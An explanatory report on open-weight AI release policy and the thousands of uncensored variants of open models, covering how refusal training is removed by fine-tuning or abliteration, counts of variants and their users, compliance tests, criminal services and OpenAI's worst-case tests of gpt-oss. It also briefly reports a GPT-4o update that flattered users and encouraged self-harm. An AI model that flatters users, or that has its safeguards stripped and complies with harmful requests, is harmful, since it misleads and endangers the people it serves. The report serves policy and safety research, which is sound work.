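# Open-weight model release policy when uncensored variants are widely available

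## Open-weight models and what a developer gives up by releasing them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and change. Developers usually release such models with some protection against misuse, mainly training to refuse harmful requests. Other people then remove the refusals and republish the model. Thousands of these uncensored variants are already in circulation, which complicates decisions about whether, when and in what form to release a new model. One view is that they make a developer's caution pointless, since anyone who wants an AI without safeguards can already get one. Another is that each stronger model released leads to stronger uncensored variants. Both views depend on what a developer gives up by releasing the weights.

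### Weights, fine-tuning and compression

A language model turns input text into output text through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Whatever the model has learned about organic chemistry or French grammar is stored in the weights, not in a separate database, so anyone who copies the file of weights copies the ability. The file can be very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models* by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. In *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*, People's Daily (2026) describes it as the largest open model in the world.

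Training is the expensive part of developing a model, and anyone who downloads released weights avoids that expense. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) puts the cost of training Meta's Llama 2 family at around $6 million, for 3.3 million hours of processor time.

Changing a finished model costs far less than building one. Fine-tuning means training it a little further on a small set of chosen examples, which shifts the weights towards a task, a language or a manner of answering. The most common form of compression rounds each weight so that it takes up less memory, which lowers quality somewhat. A model with 27 billion weights needs about 54 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight and about 14 at four bits, which fits on a good desktop graphics card. Most downloads are of much smaller models. On Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing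 models, those with under a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date and those above 100 billion for 1%, according to the financial site Wallstreetcn (2026), in a Chinese-language account of the platform's summer report.

Companies and journalists often loosely call these models open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, asks for an account of the training data. Mozilla (2026), in *The State of Open Source AI*, checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with one. The weights are enough for users to alter a model, but not to rebuild it or check what went into it.

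The usual alternative to releasing weights is hosted access. The weights stay on a provider's servers, and users send requests through a website or a programming interface (an API) and receive only the answers. Open-weight models can be hosted too, but other companies can host them alongside the developer. Artificial Analysis lists 18 hosts for Kimi K3.1 Pro, including its developer, Moonshot.

### Which safeguards survive a release

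System-level safeguards are protections that a host runs around a model, such as filters on requests and answers, monitoring for misuse, and account bans. Model-level safeguards are built into the weights, and the main one is the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

A developer loses its system-level safeguards for anyone who runs a private copy of the model. It can publish filters alongside the weights, but as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a user who holds the model can trivially disable them. The developer also cannot monitor use or ban users, because no requests reach it. A company that hosts the model for customers can add its own filters, but that company decides whether to do so, and customers who dislike its decision can switch hosts or run the model themselves.

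Refusal training still works after a model is downloaded, so someone who runs the model unmodified will meet the same refusals as a user of the developer's own website. But it can be removed with little effort by changing the weights. Casper and colleagues report that the leading methods for making a model resist harmful behaviour have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small update of the weights. The best defences that outside testers had examined lasted several hundred steps. Even if a model withstood thousands, an attacker might need only minutes of computing and tens of dollars to break it. Each misuser doesn't have to repeat the work, because an altered copy is as easy to share as the original.

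Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is harder to reverse than training a model to refuse, because there is less for a tamperer to bring back. Several experiments with biological topics have gone well, but the evidence is uneven. One attempt to apply the idea to gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, had no useful effect. A model can also use information it never learned in training if someone supplies it later. In another experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, a model without knowledge of biological threats answered questions about them once the researchers gave it a text containing the answers.

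A developer that releases a model's weights loses all ability to take back a mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues were writing.

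Users also talk hosted models out of their refusals, and where a host sells fine-tuning as a service, customers can use it to weaken the safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is inherently safe. But unlike the developer of an open-weight model, a host who discovers a vulnerability can fix it for everyone at once.

### Five properties with two sides

Kapoor and colleagues attribute both the benefits and the harms of open models to the same five properties: broader access, greater customisability, local use, irreversibility and weak monitoring. A developer can therefore remove little of the harm without also losing some of the benefit.

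Broader access lets a startup build a product, or a university laboratory run an experiment, on a model that neither could have afforded to train, but it also gives fraudsters the same access. Rules about who may use the weights do not help much. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within weeks users were sharing copies without its consent. The need for hardware and expertise still keeps some people out, whatever their motives.

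The largest visible result of open release comes from customisation. By late November 2026 developers had built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's (2026) account of Hugging Face's autumn report. Some serve languages and trades that the original developer would never have catered for. Kapoor and colleagues add the political argument that the developer of a closed model decides alone what counts as acceptable behaviour, while an open model lets many people decide for themselves. Some people set no limits, and the plainest harm in the paper comes from image models that users fine-tuned to make sexual pictures of particular people without consent. Once someone has published such a model, a person with no technical skill can use it.

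When a model runs locally, the data stay on the user's own device or servers. This matters to hospitals and banks because law or professional duty may forbid them to send records to an outside company. A local model also works without an internet connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a diseased cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone. A person planning a crime gets the same privacy, and no provider keeps a log for the police to request.

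A developer cannot reverse the release of a model's weights. It can ask platforms to stop distributing them, but existing copies remain. This permanence is mostly a loss for safety, but it is valuable for science. Companies regularly retire hosted models, and a researcher whose experiment relied on one can then no longer repeat it. A business that builds on open weights also runs no risk that its supplier will withdraw the model or quietly change it.

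With weak monitoring, the developer cannot see misuse or intervene. Some legitimate work needs this freedom from oversight. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study that simulated how people behave online, including toxic speech that the filters on most closed models would have suppressed. Some monitoring is still possible, because dedicated hosting companies know which models they serve and could cooperate with developers. The developer also loses a commercial advantage, since it no longer receives the conversations and feedback that closed competitors use to improve their products. The policy debate loses evidence too, because nobody can count the harms with any confidence without observing how people use open models, and a low count of known incidents may mean only that few came to light.

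### The range of release choices

Release options range from closed to open. The main ones differ in what outsiders receive and in what the developer can still do after release.

| Form of access | What outsiders receive | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Nothing | Everything |
| Hosted access | Answers only | Filter, monitor, ban users, repair or withdraw the model |
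| Hosted fine-tuning | Answers from a version they have adapted on the host's servers | The same, and inspect the training examples |
| Vetted access | Hosted access or the weights, for approved people | Choose the users; recall hosted access, but not weights already handed over |
| Split deployment | Part of the weights, with the rest on a server | Shut the server down |
| Open weights | All the weights | Publish a better version and hope that users switch |

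A developer can move down this table over time. In a staged release, it might host the model for some months or open it to a small group of testers, watch for unexpected uses, and then decide whether to publish the weights. Casper and colleagues favour such steps because the developer can still adjust its safeguards or its plans during them. A developer can publish a hosted model's weights at any time, but it cannot withdraw them afterwards.

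The options in the middle of the table are weaker than they look. Vetting works well for hosted access, where the host can shut out a user who breaks the rules. For released weights, it works only if every recipient keeps the file private, which didn't happen with LLaMA. With split deployment, an attacker may be able to reconstruct the part kept on the server, especially if it is small. Split deployment is also slow, because data has to travel between the user's machine and the server for each piece of text the model generates. Researchers have also tried encrypting the model so that only the developer can prepare inputs for it, but existing methods handle models with tens of millions of weights, and the leading open models have hundreds of billions or more.

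A developer can also use an open-weight model's licence to forbid certain uses, but it can hardly enforce the terms against someone it cannot see, and a criminal will ignore them. Many developers no longer try to restrict use this way. The Decoder reports in *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development* that the current flagship models come with standard permissive licences that allow almost any use, modification or resale, whereas earlier versions restricted commercial use.

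### Who makes the leading models, and who wants them

At the end of 2026 the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Chinese developers hold the first twelve places in Artificial Analysis' ranking of models above 150 billion weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is first, followed by models from Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.ai (GLM-5.3). The best closed models are American and are some months ahead. Some American companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia and the startups Thinking Machines Lab and Arcee AI, publish large open models of their own. But Wallstreetcn reports that most of the American open models above 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones.

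Developers can still earn money from a model after giving its weights away. The Chinese original of the People's Daily article lists paid hosting, platforms for AI agents and fine-tuning services among the ways they do this. Nvidia and AMD have another motive, since the models they publish are largely tuned to run well on their own chips.

Businesses want open weights first of all because they are cheap. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had a list price of $4.40 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text) when Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 cost $50, and the cheaper model did better in one test of web page design, according to ifeng. A firm that runs its own copy also keeps its data in-house and does not depend on one supplier. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but the open models reached production less often, by 12 percentage points.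 Mozilla blames poor tooling rather than weak models. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that a great many companies cannot use Chinese models at all because of where they come from. Some fear hidden manipulation of the model's output, which nobody can rule out without seeing the training data.

Open weights appeal to researchers because they make a model's internals available for study. Research on how a model represents a concept, or on how easily its safeguards fail, often requires the weights, and safety researchers outside the large companies took up DeepSeek's R1 for this reason. But the weights alone are not enough to trace a bias to its origin in the training data or to establish whether a model was trained on a test's questions.

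Governments have come to see open models as a source of independence and influence. Singapore's national AI programme built SEA-LION v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on Qwen. A Swiss public consortium trained its own national model on public supercomputers and released the data and code along with the weights. Chinese state media present open weights as help for poorer countries that could not buy frontier AI, as in Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). In the United States, the Department of Energy has started a Genesis Open Models Initiative to promote open-weight models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants Washington to go much further and commit tens of billions of dollars to American open models, partly on safety grounds. He argues that if the world is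 going to build on open weights, they should come from a country able to develop safeguards that users cannot easily remove. His argument depends on those safeguards, and according to the evidence Casper and colleagues assembled, developers do not yet have them.

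## Uncensored variants: how many there are and who makes and uses them

Published counts of uncensored variants range from about 6,000 to more than 12,000. Much of the variation comes from what each researcher counted.

### What counts as an uncensored variant

An uncensored variant is a copy of an open-weight model that has been modified to stop it from refusing harmful requests. The change is in the weights, so it persists across conversations. Most makers either fine-tune the model or use abliteration, which edits the weights directly. Some merge a variant with another model to combine their abilities. Few variants comply with every request, and those in published tests still refuse a fair number.

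A jailbreak is a prompt, such as a role-play scenario, that also gets a model to answer something it would normally refuse. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) notes that a jailbreak takes some skill to write and that the company hosting the model may be able to block it, whereas the user of an uncensored variant can simply ask.

Someone who trains a model for a criminal task, such as writing phishing emails, tries to teach it a skill as well as remove its reluctance, and one round of training can do both. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced 454 models to training data with harmful content and 183 to data from which someone had only deleted refusals and ethical objections. A model's name is not a reliable guide to which kind of training it had. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found several variants advertised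 by their makers for cyberattacks, but an advertisement does not show that the maker taught the model anything new.

Developers also publish base models, which have had no refusal training. A base model may well answer a harmful request without anyone having modified it. An early chatbot that criminals sold on underground forums reportedly ran on GPT-J, a base model from the research group EleutherAI. Other models have weak refusal training. In Sokhansanj's tests, one unmodified DeepSeek model complied with 39% of unsafe requests, more than twice the rate of any other unmodified model.

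These distinctions matter for release policy. People make uncensored variants by undoing a developer's safety training, so a developer might hope to prevent them by making that training harder to undo. That wouldn't help with a raw model or a weakly trained one, which had little or no safety training to begin with.

### The 10a Labs census

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed count. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms and their Chinese and Japanese equivalents, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. This turned up 17,727 repositories, which are pages that hold a model's files. The same model can be in many repositories. The company then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the results and filter out the 30% that were false hits, leaving 12,360 repositories dating from January 2024 to early March 2026.

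| Type of repository | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original uncensored variants | 3,471 | 28% |
| Compressed redistributions | 8,164 | 66% |
| Merges with other models | 547 | 4% |
| Malicious datasets | 178 | 1% |

A redistribution is a repackaged copy of an existing variant, usually compressed to run on ordinary hardware. The redistributor removes no safeguards, because the original's maker already has. Each original has about 2.4 redistributions on average, but they are very unevenly spread. One producer's 192 originals have roughly 1,800 redistributions, and without that producer the average falls to about 1.9.

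Heavy copying is normal on Hugging Face, whether or not a model is uncensored. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the descendants of an ordinary IBM model, Granite 3.1, and found that 13 of the 18 models made directly from it were compressed versions. The study also counted 1.86 million models on the platform, so uncensored variants make up well under 1% of them.

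The census's labels are a serious weakness because GPT-5 classified each repository in a single pass and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown. Mistaken labels could make the total too high or too low. The search also missed variants with innocuous names and descriptions, and it did not cover private repositories, direct downloads or Chinese platforms such as ModelScope and Gitee. These omissions make the total too low, perhaps by a good deal. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they had identified on Hugging Face were also available on other platforms.

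Other counts differ because they use different methods. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories by September 2025, using search terms that included "roleplay" and "unlock", which also match models that nobody has uncensored. Lin and colleagues reached 11,598 by July 2025. They started from a small set of models with known labels and inferred the status of the rest from their descriptions, parent models and training data. They counted any model without proper safeguards, including raw ones. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, against about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker gives more than 6,500 for July, using a wider set of labels. The totals cannot be added together or read as one series, but every researcher who tracked the numbers over time found rapid growth. According to 10a Labs, production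 sped up further once automated removal software appeared in November 2025.

A better census would identify variants from their weights instead of from what people write about them. Casper and colleagues explain why nobody can yet do this across a whole platform. Tracing which models on Hugging Face were derived from which others would take millions of pairwise comparisons, and current methods do not handle merged models. Developers can hide identifying marks in a model, but compression and fine-tuning can make those marks undetectable.

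All three academic and industry counts cover only text-generating models. Casper and colleagues note that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, so the counts omit one of the clearest harms from altered open-weight models.

### Many producers and a few copiers

10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that produce uncensored variants and at least 1,011 that repackage them. Only 24% of the producers do both. Most producers (61%) published a single variant, while the 22 most active made 31% of all original variants.

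Copying is far more concentrated. Three accounts published 52% of the copies, and the largest alone published 36%. The owner of the third-largest account claims to belong to the largest account's team, so even these figures understate the concentration. Together those two accounts published about 40% of all copies.

10a Labs saw no sign that producers and copiers coordinate. The largest copier takes requests from the public, with about 3,000 discussions so far, and converts models through a partly automated process. Uncensored models are incidental to the third-largest copier, making up 364 of the more than 26,000 models in its collection. A conversion service of this kind processes whatever people upload or request, so its operator can keep a variant in circulation without any particular interest in what the variant does. The copies can remain available even if the producer or the platform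 removes the original.

Some uncensored variants are also produced commercially. One company that sells access to AI models, including mainstream closed ones, paid a well-known producer to make an uncensored variant of a Mistral model. Volunteers then published 73 repackaged copies of it, and 77 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub use either the variant or the company's paid service. Selling access to uncensored variants seems to be unusual. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models.

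### Which models people uncensor

Of the altered models that 10a Labs found, 57% derive from Western models, 38% from Chinese models, and 1% from models made in other countries. The rest have no identifiable parent. Meta's Llama is the parent of 52% of the Western group, followed by Google's Gemma with 17% and Mistral's models with 15%. Alibaba's Qwen is the parent of 80% of the Chinese group.

These totals cover more than two years, during which the share based on Chinese models rose rapidly. Chinese models were the base for 1% of new uncensored repositories in the first quarter of 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Since then their share has moved between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributes the shift to availability, because Qwen became one of the most widely used open families and the people who uncensor models work with what is popular. Individual producers still differ in which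 base models they choose. The one with the 192 originals takes 61% from Chinese families, while another prolific producer takes 83% from Western ones.

Small models are the most common. Those with 3 to 8 billion weights make up 41% of the entries, and Sokhansanj found that the most common size is about 8 billion, which suits a mid-range graphics card. The leading open models are hundreds of times larger. A count of variants therefore mainly reflects small models that run at home, and it does not show how many variants come close to the best open models in ability.

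### How often the variants comply

A repository labelled "uncensored" may contain a model that still refuses unsafe requests. To check, Sokhansanj gave 50 such requests to 20 variants and five unmodified models and measured the compliance rate, the share of requests that a model answered in part or in full. The unmodified models averaged 19.2% and the variants 80.0%. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as a phishing script aimed at elderly people, rose from almost zero to more than 75%, one of the largest increases. Compliance with requests for biased or racist content rose least. Model size made no consistent difference, and a variant with 14 billion weights ranked sixth.

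GPT-5 graded the answers, and its grades matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.3% of a sample of 300. The comparison with unmodified models is weaker, because most of the 20 variants do not descend from any of the five unmodified models tested. Some of the requests also count as unsafe only under one government's rules. One example is a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which breaches Chinese rules on AI content. The compliance rate combines such requests with serious ones, and it does not measure whether the answers would work.

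Lin and colleagues sampled 12 uncensored variants made by each of four methods and compared them with the models they came from by giving both 55 harmful requests.

| How the variant was made | Variant's compliance | Parent's compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | 78% | 21% |
| Abliteration | 68% | 13% |
| Merging | 66% | 62% |
| Compression | 68% | 72% |

Further training and abliteration account for nearly all the change. The merged and compressed models were mostly made from models that were already uncensored, and compression changed their behaviour little. This supports the 10a Labs approach of treating redistributions as working copies. But Lin and colleagues used a cruder measure than Sokhansanj's. They counted an answer as compliant if it contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases, so nonsense would count as compliance and a full answer with a standard disclaimer would not.

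No single compliance rate describes all uncensored variants, because results depend on which variants are tested, what they are asked and who grades the answers. An earlier version of Sokhansanj's paper put the average at 74.1%, the figure 10a Labs quotes. In CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, reports rates of 89% and 100% for two publicly available variants that his team asked for help with terrorism. In all the tests, altered models complied far more often than ordinary ones.

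### Repositories, downloads and people

Nobody knows how many people use uncensored variants. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for the 8,608 repositories, with figures missing for 837 of them. That total is not much more than the 38.4 million downloads that one popular model, Alibaba's unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had at the same time.

Download counts can overstate or understate the number of users. Hugging Face counts a new download when someone runs a model on a fresh machine, so one person can generate dozens. But a website that downloads a variant once can serve it to thousands of people.

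The figures in Lin and colleagues' paper are much higher, at an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million altogether. That total overstates the reach of models that someone stripped of safeguards, because seven of the ten most downloaded entries are original releases from Mistral and EleutherAI, including the raw Mistral 7B with 20 million downloads. Those seven account for about 73 million of the total, and none is an uncensored variant in the sense used here.

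Downloads are even more concentrated than copying. Five accounts served 60.6% of the downloads that Sokhansanj tracked, and 20 accounts served 85.8%. How much people use the compressed copies is less clear. By Sokhansanj's calculation, they make up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, which would mean that most go unused. But the calculation counts any unlabelled model as uncompressed. The account that 10a Labs identifies as the largest publisher of compressed copies had 21.5% of all the downloads by itself, so the true share is probably well above 10%.

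### Applications built on uncensored variants

Software that uses uncensored variants gives better evidence of what people want them for. 10a Labs screened 44,705 candidate projects on GitHub and found 1,643 applications that include, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots make up 37% of these applications, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools make up 16% each. Most of the rest are for erotic role-play, storytelling, coding and specialised tasks.

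10a Labs classed 411 of these 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It classed none as benign, so even a tool that summarises documents counts as ambiguous. The company justifies this by arguing that the makers chose uncensored models deliberately. That is often true, but some may have picked one because it was the easiest to install.

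Lin and colleagues did a similar search and found a much smaller share of malicious applications. Two security professionals reviewed the projects by hand and identified 229 applications that used models from the uncensored list. Most had benign purposes. Only 14, or 6%, offered what the researchers called malicious services, all for erotic role-play or storytelling. The two samples come from different dates and search terms, and the earlier study defined a model without safeguards more broadly. Even so, the drop from 25% to 6% shows how much the malicious share depends on who defines "malicious". Neither figure measures the share of users who mean harm.

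Many of the applications have few followers. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark) in total, an average of seven each, and one cluster of 109 projects had more than a third of the stars. The collection's 9 dedicated malware generators and 257 cybersecurity tools add ordinary programming and prompts to existing variants without further changing the weights. Another 110 projects mention the messaging app Telegram, where a bot lets people use a variant without installing anything.

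About 30 new applications appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, as Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with a single command, was spreading. Automated removal software multiplied the supply of variants only months later. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14%. Thirty percent of the applications use the same family of variants, mainly because Ollama offers it by default.

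10a Labs concludes that use of uncensored variants depends more on how easy they are to install than on how many exist. The dominance of one easily installed family is good evidence for this. The timing is weaker evidence, because people were building more AI applications of every kind in 2025 and the study has no comparison group of projects that use ordinary models. If the conclusion is right, adding one variant to a convenient catalogue may increase actual use far more than adding another thousand to Hugging Face.

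### Criminal services

Lin and colleagues also looked for commercial websites that run on models without safeguards. They began with 853 AI services listed in online directories, narrowed them to 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text, and identified the underlying models for 65. Of these, 52 used at least one open model from the uncensored list. Erotic role-play was the most common service, offered by 37 sites. Ten offered help with hacking or malicious code.

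The paper calls all of these malicious services, which is too broad a term for erotic fiction between consenting adults. But some of the material is plainly criminal. One role-play site with more than 14,000 active users reportedly offered scenarios of child sexual abuse. Its operator prohibits these scenarios and had begun removing them, but users found ways around the rules. The site disguised its uncensored variants by renaming them and charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month, with ordinary models such as GPT-4o included in the more expensive tiers. This mixture is typical, as about 71% of the 52 sites also offered closed models or open ones with their safeguards intact.

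The researchers found less on three criminal forums, where 32 of 16,106 listings were about models on their list. About 20 of these advertised a service. In the others, experienced users explained how to set up a private chatbot instead of paying for one of the criminal ones on sale. The search relied on the names of known models, which sellers have reason to hide, so 32 is a minimum. The listings show that some criminals knew of the models and recommended them to each other, but not how many took the advice or succeeded in anything as a result.

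The evidence of terrorist use is even thinner. NPR cites a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. Hadley rightly argues that uncensored variants suit terrorists unusually well because they are cheap, easy to adapt and hard to detect. His organisation has also recorded more than 30 cases in which AI assisted a real plot or attack, but that figure covers AI tools in general, not just uncensored variants.

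### Legitimate uses

Ordinary models refuse many harmless requests because the topic resembles a dangerous one. Security staff need to examine malware and attack their own systems to find weaknesses, so a model that refuses to discuss either is of little help. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without safeguards help with security research and catching criminals. Police can use them to simulate a terrorist attack. Researchers need them too, and Hadley's team included two in its test to see how an unprotected model behaves.

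Other uses are unrelated to crime. Writers of violent or erotic fiction want a model that won't refuse to continue a scene. Lin and colleagues found 390 models that their makers described as suitable for medical advice or anatomy, where frank questions can trigger refusals. The paper lists these under malicious functions, which again shows how loosely the word "malicious" can be applied.

People also alter models to remove political censorship. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, financial firms have hesitated to use models derived from Chinese ones, partly for fear that inherited censorship would distort the answers. A bank might ask about risk in the Chinese property market, for example. The company CTGT built a model to study this censorship. A general uncensored variant removes both political censorship and refusals about weapons,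 although someone who wants answers on political subjects needs only the censorship removed.

Some people object in principle to letting a few companies set the limits. The developer of one tool for removing restrictions told NPR that unrestricted models should not be a privilege of the powerful. A user can accept this argument without wanting help with anything illegal. Sokhansanj suggests that developers could meet part of the demand with models that adapt to the values of a community or an individual, so that a novelist or a nurse would not have to choose between a model that refuses too much and one with no limits.

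## How dangerous a model is once its safeguards are gone

A model can help someone do harm only if it answers the request instead of refusing, and the answer is correct and complete enough to use. Removing refusals gets the model to answer but doesn't add any knowledge of chemistry or programming, so the danger depends on what the model learned in training. Sokhansanj's compliance rates measure only how often models answer.

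### A model that complies and still fails

*Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) separated willingness from ability with a programming exercise. The researchers asked three sizes of a Qwen coding model to rewrite 70 safe programs so that each contained a common flaw that lets an outsider tamper with a database. Developers of flaw-detecting tools need such programs as training material. Each model attempted the exercise three times with its refusals intact and three times with them removed. Automated checkers looked for the flaw, and two of the researchers reviewed whatever the checkers flagged.

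The first figure in each cell below is for 20 longer web applications and the second for 50 short programs.

| Model size (weights) | Refused, before removal | Succeeded, before removal | Succeeded, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0% / 7% | 32% / 50% | 25% / 48% |
| 7 billion | 73% / 5% | 22% / 94% | 90% / 89% |
| 14 billion | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 88% / 97% |

After their refusals were removed, none of the three models refused more than 2% of the requests, so compliance rates did not distinguish them. Yet the smallest model failed more than half the time. It would copy the safe program and add a comment, or change the wrong part. It had rarely refused before, so removing its refusals did not improve its results. The largest model had looked incapable before the removal only because it refused every request.

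A competent programmer can easily plant this flaw, and would get no uplift from a small model that complies with every request but usually fails at the task. A novice who can't tell the model's good answers from its bad ones would get little uplift. The experiment covers only one flaw and one model family. The two larger models score about the same, probably because the task is too easy to show a difference between them.

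A model can also become much more compliant but only slightly more useful. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites an experiment in which removing refusals raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but the score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. *Ablating Safety* (2026) labels answers that neither refuse nor help "useless non-refusal", and treats a fall in refusals as evidence of usefulness only if task scores also rise.

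### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine a model's willingness and ability in one measure. They define its effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, actionable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in that capability between a model with its safeguards removed and the same model with them intact.

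Measuring this directly would take a set of truly dangerous questions with expert answers, which would itself be dangerous to publish. The researchers, who work at the safety organisation FAR.AI, therefore estimate it with a product:

effective dangerous capability ≈ compliance rate × accuracy

The compliance rate comes from 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Accuracy comes from a separate multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 harmless questions on related knowledge.

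The tests covered five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Among the Llama models, accuracy in biology rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly affected it. But most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the modified ones complied with up to 95%. If a model's score is its accuracy multiplied by its compliance rate, then at 95% compliance the smallest model would score about 0.52 and the largest about 0.81, while most of the originals scored below 0.05. The gap between original and modified models therefore widens as models grow, and the Qwen models showed the same pattern.

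With safeguards in place, the score stayed roughly flat as model size increased. A developer who tested only the released versions would see little difference in score between a model with 1 billion weights and one with 405 billion.

The trend is more reliable than the values. Each multiple-choice question has four options, so a model that guessed at random and never refused would score 0.25. Choosing the right option is also much easier than writing a workable plan. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product overstates the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. Both model families date from 2024.

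### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In worst-case testing, testers remove a model's safeguards and also train it in harmful skills. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a technically skilled attacker who could collect specialised data and spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. The researchers simulated this attacker by training the larger of the two gpt-oss models with OpenAI's own training system.

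The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its scores on general tests. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser, answer specialist questions and find errors in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

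The researchers mainly compared the results with those of o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models. They also used three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and, in biology, human experts for comparison. OpenAI's safety policy sets a threshold called High. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

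The biology version did well on written questions and less well on questions close to laboratory work. On long-form questions about biological threats, gpt-oss as released scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version exceeded the expert baseline of about 20%. But the retrained version scored below experts at finding faults in both published laboratory procedures (expert baseline 54%) and unpublished ones (36.4%). It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored lower on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1.

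Training made little difference in cybersecurity. The retrained model scored 3 points below o3 on professional-level challenges, and no model broke through any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how these results affected the release. OpenAI first asked whether an attacker could raise the model to High, and its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this training had not done so. OpenAI then concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, because on most tests at least one existing open model scored at or near the same level.

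OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art, partly because of two models released during testing. It had first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models, so their comparison understates what an attacker could do with those models and overstates how much gpt-oss added. They also warn that a series of releases could reach dangerous levels without any single one making a large step.

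OpenAI evaluated its own model but asked outsiders to examine the method. Reviewers from SecureBio and the evaluator METR, along with the researcher Daniel Kang, made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

### What has changed since August 2025

The finding applies to one model at one date, and the models in the comparison are now old. Moonshot's leading open model, for example, is now Kimi K3.1 Pro, not K2. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating one closed system, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology. Since the best open models trail the best closed ones by months, some open models have probably reached that level by now, though only worst-case tests of those models could confirm it.

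Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), in *Abliterated, but Better?*, report newer cybersecurity results for two current open models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. In one test, CyberGym, a model receives the code of a real program and a description of a known flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. In runs by an outside provider, the unmodified DeepSeek model solved 48% of 1,507 tasks and the GLM model 54%. These tasks differ from OpenAI's, and some of the flaws may have been in the models' training data. Still, the results concern flaws in real software, and OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss doesn't show how far an attacker could push models like these.

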